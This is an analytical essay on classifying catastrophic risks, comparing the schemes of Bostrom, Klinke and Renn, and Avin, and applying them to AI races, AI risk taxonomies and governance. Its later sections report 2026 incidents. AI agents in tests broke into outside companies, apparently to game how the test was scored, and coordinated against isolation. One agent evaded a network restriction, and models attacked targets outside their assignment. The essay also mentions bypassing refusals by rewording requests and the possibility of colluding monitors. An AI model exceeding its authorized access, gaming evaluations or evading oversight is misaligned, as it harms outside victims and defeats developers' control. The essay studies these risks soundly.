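A black ball would not fit any of Klinke and Renn's six classes. They leave out risks of great damage with a probability close to one, because such risks are plainly unacceptable and need no further analysis. That is sensible when the probability is known, but the vulnerable world hypothesis concerns technologies that nobody has yet identified, and people may disagree about whether a particular one makes devastation extremely likely.

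Classifying a risk also takes judgement. At a meeting in 2003, Ortwin Renn recommended five approaches, adding routine management for everyday risks and outright prevention for imminent danger. FoodNavigator's *Managing risk, the best approach for Europe?* (2003) reports that he listed "green biotechnology" as a case for precaution and "genetic engineering" as a case for public discussion. The two overlap heavily because green biotechnology includes genetically modified crops, so a company and its critics could each choose the class whose strategy they preferred.

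### One blackout in three classifications

If electricity and communications failed across several continents for months, the damage might still not reach Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation, but it could come close if food and water ran out. A shorter or more local failure would be too small to count.

Under Bostrom's types, the answer depends on the cause. If a software update passed every reasonable test and then disabled the grids, it was a hidden risk, and better testing or a staged release might have prevented it. If a few extremists attacked the grids, it was a small-group risk, which calls for policing and tighter access to control systems. If a government attacked because it feared a rival was about to, it was a powerful-actor risk (Type-2a), and the remedies include secure backups and an agreement between the two rivals. If thousands of companies had saved money by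 not keeping spare parts, it was partly a many-actor risk, and a common standard could have helped.

A solar storm could have the same effect without belonging to any of the types. The most powerful one on record, in 1859, disrupted telegraph lines but did little other harm, because hardly anybody depended on electricity. A storm of the same strength would be far more dangerous today. No single invention caused that increase, so this is the kind of danger that Manheim describes.

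An analyst using the scheme by Avin and colleagues could start before knowing the cause. Utilities would fail first, followed by food, water and health care. Avin and colleagues note that a long disruption of utilities could do more harm than whatever caused it. The damage could spread through connected grids or, in a cyber attack, at the speed of digital communication. These observations lead to measures such as grids that can split into separate sections, manual controls, and water pumps that do not need the grid.

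Under Klinke and Renn's scheme, a blackout of a few weeks looks like a Cyclops risk, because the damage would be great and fairly predictable while the probability is uncertain. The strategy would be to improve the estimates, strengthen equipment and plan for emergencies. A blackout that lasted for months on several continents would be a Pythia risk, because nobody could predict the damage well either. Precaution would then mean keeping older ways of doing essential jobs until officials understood the consequences of losing them.

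| Classification | Starting point | Responses that stand out | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's types | Who acts and why | Testing, policing, agreements between states, common standards | Natural causes, and how people would live until the power returned |
| Avin and colleagues | Which systems fail and how the damage spreads | Separable grids, manual controls, independent water and food supplies | An attacker who would also target the backups, and firms that gain by not having any |
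| Klinke and Renn | How much is known about damage and probability | Better estimates, emergency plans, keeping older methods | Who has to change their behaviour, and how one failure leads to another |

When the power grid and the phone network depend on each other, a slightly worse fault could cause a much longer blackout. Suppose that mobile-phone masts have batteries for eight hours, and that engineers who cannot phone each other need four days to restart the grid. If they can restart it in seven hours, power returns the same day. If they need nine, the phones fail first and the blackout lasts for days. Batteries that last two hours longer would prevent this, whether the cause was a storm, an attack or a faulty update. An analyst who considered only who might attack the grid could easily overlook the batteries, though better batteries alone would not stop an attacker from trying again.

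### Have governments used these classifications?

Several official bodies have taken an interest in classifications like these, but that is different from using one to choose a response. The German council that developed the criteria and the six classes only advised its government. Many governments have since adopted versions of the precautionary principle, and Renn, Stirling and Müller-Herold, in *The Precautionary Principle*, find them in national, European Union and international law. But lawmakers can require precaution without using the six classes, and the European Commission published its policy on the principle in 2000, two years before Klinke and Renn's paper.

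The United Nations has come closest. The Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, which 187 member states adopted in 2015, takes account of many human factors that affect vulnerability, but Avin and colleagues say it was developed for natural disasters, not technological ones. In 2023 the UN's disaster-risk office, UNDRR, extended the approach to global catastrophes in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*. The report lists features that such hazards may share, including technological origins, a tendency to erode trust and cooperation, and the ability to overwhelm established systems for response and recovery. *What could go wrong?*, a post on the blog Existential Crunch, explains that the report covers hazards that could set off a global cascade when they meet the right vulnerabilities and exposures. Liu and colleagues use the same division into hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures.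 The report analyses the dangers and recommends changes in how governments handle them, but governments would still have to act on it.

None of these documents records a government choosing a response because a danger belonged to one of Bostrom's types, Klinke and Renn's classes or the other categories. An agency may have done so without publishing its reasons.

Governments choose responses by category within a single field, as the US did in its July 2026 policy on high-risk biological research. The officials who wrote that policy did not need to compare pathogens with dangers in other fields, such as power cuts. Arnscheidt and colleagues recommend that governments set up central risk offices to monitor all the contributors to global catastrophe. Officials in such an office would have to make those comparisons, so a general classification would be more useful to them than to a health or energy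 ministry.

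## Classifying the dangers of advanced AI

Advanced AI could fit all four of Bostrom's types at once. A terrorist could use it to plan an attack, rival companies could release it before it is safe, millions of firms could hand decisions to it to save money, and a developer could overlook a danger in it. Bostrom's own example, in a note on "Castle Bravissimo", is a race to build machine superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which he suggests could become a real powerful-actor risk (Type-2a). The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks.

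At least one company has written this choice into its rules. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

### Why a race makes developers less careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled such a race mathematically:

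- Each of n teams has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s finishes first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A second number, μ, measures how much skill matters relative to cutting safety. If μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and if it is small, a team can easily win by cutting safety.

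Suppose that no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included, and that all choose the same s. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

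s = μ / (e × n)

If this is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Although no team wants a disaster, the chance rises to 80 per cent with five teams.

The teams may also know their own capabilities, or everybody's. The table applies the paper's formulas to a few cases.

| μ | e | Teams | Risk if nobody's capability is known | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows all of them |
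|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance of capabilities is always safest in this model, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. At that level, the runner-up could overtake only by accepting so much risk that winning would not be worth it. With e at 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, and a tie for the lead allows none. Anthropic's revised rule follows the same logic.

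More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, but not always. When each team knows only its own capability, with μ at 6 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2.1 to 0.5 per cent. The risk falls because only weak teams cut safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than to beat one.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that careless development can cause a disaster, and their race has a single finish line, so their percentages are not forecasts. Real developers release one model after another and can learn from smaller failures. They also publish test results, so the last column fits them best. The direction of each effect is more useful than the percentages, especially the finding that a close race between hostile teams is dangerous even when all of them understand the risk.

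### Classifications made for AI

In 2019 most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this division draws attention to the last step before the harm, when somebody misuses a system or the system malfunctions. They added a structural perspective, which considers how technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape the technology.

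Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim in time for an emergency stop. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Better software would not have removed these pressures, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe also recommend regulation, legal liability and international norms.

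They consider a risk structural if changing one person's behaviour would leave it about the same. This test is close to the one that separates a hidden risk (Type-0) from a powerful-actor risk, which asks whether the actors would still have gone ahead if they had coordinated. But "structural" covers both a contest between two governments and the separate choices of a million firms. Bostrom distinguishes these cases, which matters because only the governments can negotiate directly.

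Later classifications divide the subject in other ways.

| Classification | Categories | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Access limits, training and monitoring for the first two; testing for mistakes; new norms or institutions for structural risks |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Several layers of safeguards, and a society better able to recover |
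| Risk dimensions and pathways, 2025 | Seven attributes, including intent, who acts and how many systems interact | A list of measures for each attribute |
| World Internet Conference, 2026 | Crime, information, critical systems, society, catastrophe | Set by how urgent and reversible the harm is |

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach, which divides the risks into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, a user instructs an AI to cause harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, while in a mistake it does not know that its actions will be harmful. Structural risks arise from interactions between many people, organizations or AI systems, where no single one is at fault. The paper warns that these areas overlap. For example, a misaligned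 AI might recruit a criminal to help it escape from its developer.

The scheme is useful to a developer because it identifies whom to guard against. Guarding against malicious users requires vetting users and training the model to refuse dangerous requests. If the model itself is misaligned, the developer needs better supervision during training and security designed as if the model were an untrustworthy employee. But Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan because a single developer can do little about them. One such risk is a race between developers, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that one company's caution may achieve little if a careless rival gets ahead.

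In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) deliberately make no policy recommendations. The risks they class as systemic come from the widespread use of AI and include lost jobs and weaker human judgement. They treat competition mainly as a pressure that makes other risks harder to manage, so a reader who looked only at their categories could overlook it.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk by several attributes instead of putting it in one category. Customer checks and stronger security suit intentional harms, while mapping how systems affect each other suits harms that arise from their interaction. This approach works well for mixed cases such as loss of control, which calls for different measures depending on whether it is sudden or gradual. In the sudden version, one very capable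 AI takes over. In the gradual version, AI displaces human workers until people can no longer support themselves or make important decisions. The gradual version closely resembles a many-actor risk (Type-2b), since each firm has a reason to automate.

Some of Chin's labels are doubtful. He describes the harm from biological weapons as "internalized", meaning it falls mainly on those involved in the activity, but most victims of a pandemic would have no connection with the attacker. He acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective, and he gives no probabilities. His scheme is better for finding possible measures than for deciding which deserves the most money.

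### Were the AI agent incidents hidden risks?

An AI agent is a system that can carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

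Anthropic had similar failures. At the end of July, it disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

None of these incidents came close to devastating civilization, so strictly speaking they fit none of Bostrom's types. But the same causes could lead to a larger disaster, and the right response depends on whether the developers were unlucky or moved too fast.

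These failures could reasonably be called small-scale hidden risks. Careful developers would test for dangerous abilities even if they had no competitors, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anybody. But developers who did not fear being overtaken could have spent longer checking that the agents were isolated. Two companies had similar failures, which could be because they shared a technical blind spot or because both were under pressure to move quickly. As with the Uber crash, the technical fault is only part of the explanation. Investigators would also need to know who decided that the isolation was good enough and what deadlines they faced.

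After July the danger was no longer hidden. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI may have misjudged its new safeguards, but it already knew that agents could behave this way. By continuing to train them, it accepted a known risk, which is closer to what happens in a race.

OpenAI did, however, pause some training for two weeks in the summer, and in September it announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. This is some evidence against the bleakest version of the race model. A visible failure can drive away a company's customers and bring lawsuits and new regulation,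 so the company bears some of the risk itself. It has less reason to stop for a danger that it can hide or that has not yet caused an incident.

The other classifications highlight different aspects of the July attack. Under Google DeepMind's scheme, it was misalignment if the agents knew that OpenAI would object, and a mistake if they thought Hugging Face was part of the exercise. It was not misuse, because no user asked for it. It also had a structural element, because so many agents acted together. Chin's main measure for a highly capable AI is to evaluate its abilities, but these incidents happened during evaluations. Developers may therefore need to contain tests of dangerous models much as biologists contain dangerous microbes.

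Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but they used evidence from before December 2025. Loss of control, as they define it, requires that people have no clear way to regain control, so the July attack does not contradict their judgement. But the attack makes that judgement less reassuring, because a large group of agents acted together against an outside company before their developer understood what was happening.

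### Restricting access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI treats hacking ability largely as a small-group risk (Type-1). On 1 September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own safety rules. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

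Restricting access to an AI model reduces the number of people able to use it in a cyberattack. It is uncertain whether such an attack could devastate civilization, since the harm depends heavily on the target, but an attacker who disabled power and water systems could kill many people. Restricted access also lets defenders use the model first to find and repair weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that it remains unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

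The restriction has several gaps. Users can sometimes get around a model's refusals by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. Attackers can also switch to another developer's system, as Shah and colleagues point out. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, create the hardest gap to close. Developers cannot recall these models, and users can remove the safeguards and run the models without monitoring.

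Open-weight models are not far behind. In September Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad measure of ability on which GPT-6 Astra scored 53. The index does not measure hacking ability, and the gap in scores does not reliably show how many months behind open models are. But if an open model matches Astra's hacking ability within a few months, OpenAI's restriction will only have delayed the danger.

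The delay could still be valuable. Suppose defenders with early access repair half the remaining serious flaws in important software every three months. If an equally capable open model arrives after six months, a quarter of the flaws will remain, compared with half if it arrives after three. This assumes users install the repairs and programmers do not add new flaws as quickly. Restricting access without a repair programme would leave attackers with nearly the same targets later.

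The same problem arises in biology, where a safeguard on one company's model does little if somebody can get equivalent help from an open one. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, though Hong and colleagues' trial found no large benefit in laboratory work.

Vetting users also assumes that the user is the source of danger. In September The Next Web reported tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with the filters that block hacking requests switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The results could differ with the filters on. But if a model behaves this way in real use, an honest,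 vetted user could set off an attack by accident.

### Can companies and governments slow the race?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate how fast they advanced, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

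In the race model, with five teams, μ and e both at 1, and nobody's capability known, the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. It would fall to 60 per cent if the teams became half as hostile, or to 50 per cent if mergers instead left only two teams. A binding agreement on complete safety would bring it to zero, but only if the teams could not cheat.

Evaluators inside the companies could make cheating harder. But they would also learn how close each company was to a breakthrough, and in the model this knowledge can increase the risk if it reaches a hostile rival. They could avoid much of this problem by reporting whether a company had kept its safety commitments without revealing what its unreleased models can do. Evaluators alone would not slow any company down, since they could only confirm that it had kept promises it chose to make.

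On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit noted that it is voluntary and has no legal force. Auditors could still embarrass a company that broke its promises. The accord does less about the race to develop AI, because a signatory that cuts safety to get ahead faces no set penalty and companies that did not sign have no obligations. The Montreal Protocol worked partly because countries that stayed out lost trade, and the accord has no comparable penalty for staying out.

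On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters. An established company may benefit from rules that are expensive for smaller rivals, but rules that covered every American developer would also remove part of the reason to cut back on safety. They would not cover developers in China.

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Like the direct link between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, the channel could stop an accident from turning into a conflict. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese network, the US government could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. But China might not believe this, and the channel does not limit what either country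 builds.

Military competition makes it harder to agree on a limit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the speed of machines. If rival governments all reason this way, both sides may build these weapons just because each suspects the other has already started.

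In November, a group of mostly Chinese experts and companies published the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which leaves out military AI. It recommends comparable safety tests and shared checks on whether developers keep their commitments. Of the 24 countries it assessed for preparedness, fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and the same was true of oversight of data, supply chains and open-source AI. The data end in August, before the White House accord and the US–China announcement, but neither would by itself have given most of the other countries a reporting system.

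### Agents without human motives

The semi-anarchic default condition assumes a "recognizably human" range of motives. Bostrom's types depend on this assumption because they separate a rare wish to destroy from ordinary motives such as fear and greed. An AI agent that caused a disaster on its own would not clearly fit either description, since it might not hate anybody, fear punishment or want money.

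An agent's aims arguably still come from people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to score well on a test that people had set, which suggests that harm doesn't require a strange or hostile motive. But most human employees who wanted a good result would also worry about prison or their reputation, and would probably have some sympathy for the victims. An agent could pursue the same result without these restraints.

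Agents also differ from people in that many of them can be copies of one model and share its flaws. If each of a million people independently has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking, the average number of attackers is one, and an attack is more likely than not but will probably involve very few people. If a million agents are copies of one model, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the model has a flaw that makes every copy attack, the average is also one, but an attack is extremely unlikely and would involve all million agents.

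Real copies receive different tasks and information, so they will not all act alike. Still, about 58 per cent of the agents in the July test joined the attack, far more than a rare, malicious minority. Their messages may have influenced each other, as one human attacker can inspire another. A developer therefore cannot infer from one agent's good behaviour that most will behave well, or use some agents to guard the others without checking whether they share the same flaw. Shah and colleagues similarly warn that an AI monitor might be misaligned and choose not to report another system.

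Threats of punishment may have no effect on an AI agent. Changing motives gives only partial protection against human attackers, but it could be much more effective with AI agents because a developer can retrain a model and replace every copy under its control. Making an AI's goals match those of the people responsible for it is called alignment.

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that faithfully follows instructions is safer when its user is responsible, but it is also more useful to a terrorist. They think developers could in principle find techniques without this drawback, and they recommend combining alignment with outside controls on the AI and good governance. A developer that measured only how often its model disobeyed could miss the added risk.

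### Would a "state of vulnerability" end in disaster?

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) make an argument about AI that resembles the vulnerable world hypothesis. AI systems keep improving, and companies and governments have growing reasons to use them for important work. Society is therefore likely to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough abilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control. Misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could then be enough to trigger it, so solving the alignment problem would not remove the danger. Stix and colleagues consider it highly likely that society will eventually face a loss-of-control threat.

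The first part of the argument is plausible. Companies already give agents wider access because it makes them more useful, and an agent that must ask permission for every step saves little time. The step from vulnerability to an eventual threat is less certain. If the chance of a trigger stayed at 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one trigger would approach 100 per cent over time. But if it started at 1 per cent and fell by a twentieth every year, the total chance would never exceed about 18 per cent. The conclusion depends on whether safety improves faster than new systems and uses add to the danger. Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely particular scenarios are.

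A loss of control also need not devastate civilization. The playbook distinguishes three degrees:

- A deviation causes some harm, but less than US security agencies would count as a national-level event.
- A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- A strict loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity falls in the middle category, which also includes much smaller disasters. The incidents of 2026 were probably deviations. Someone could accept that a loss of control will happen eventually and still expect people to contain it.

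The practical advice from Stix and colleagues does not depend on their prediction. They want officials to consider where people use an AI system, what it can access and what it may do without asking permission. For example, an agent that plans maintenance at a power station might need to read the sensors but not control the turbines. They also recommend emergency plans, strict monitoring and tests designed for the place where the system will work. These measures could hold the vulnerability "in a condition of perennial suspension", so that a malfunction would not lead to a catastrophe.

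Such restrictions would have to last as long as the vulnerability did, and competition would keep weakening them. If one company's agent needed approval to act and its rival's did not, many customers would choose the rival's because it was faster. A rule limiting agents' permissions in power stations, hospitals and other critical sites would be easier to maintain if it applied to every supplier. Regulators could enforce it at those sites, so it would also cover agents built on open-weight or foreign models.
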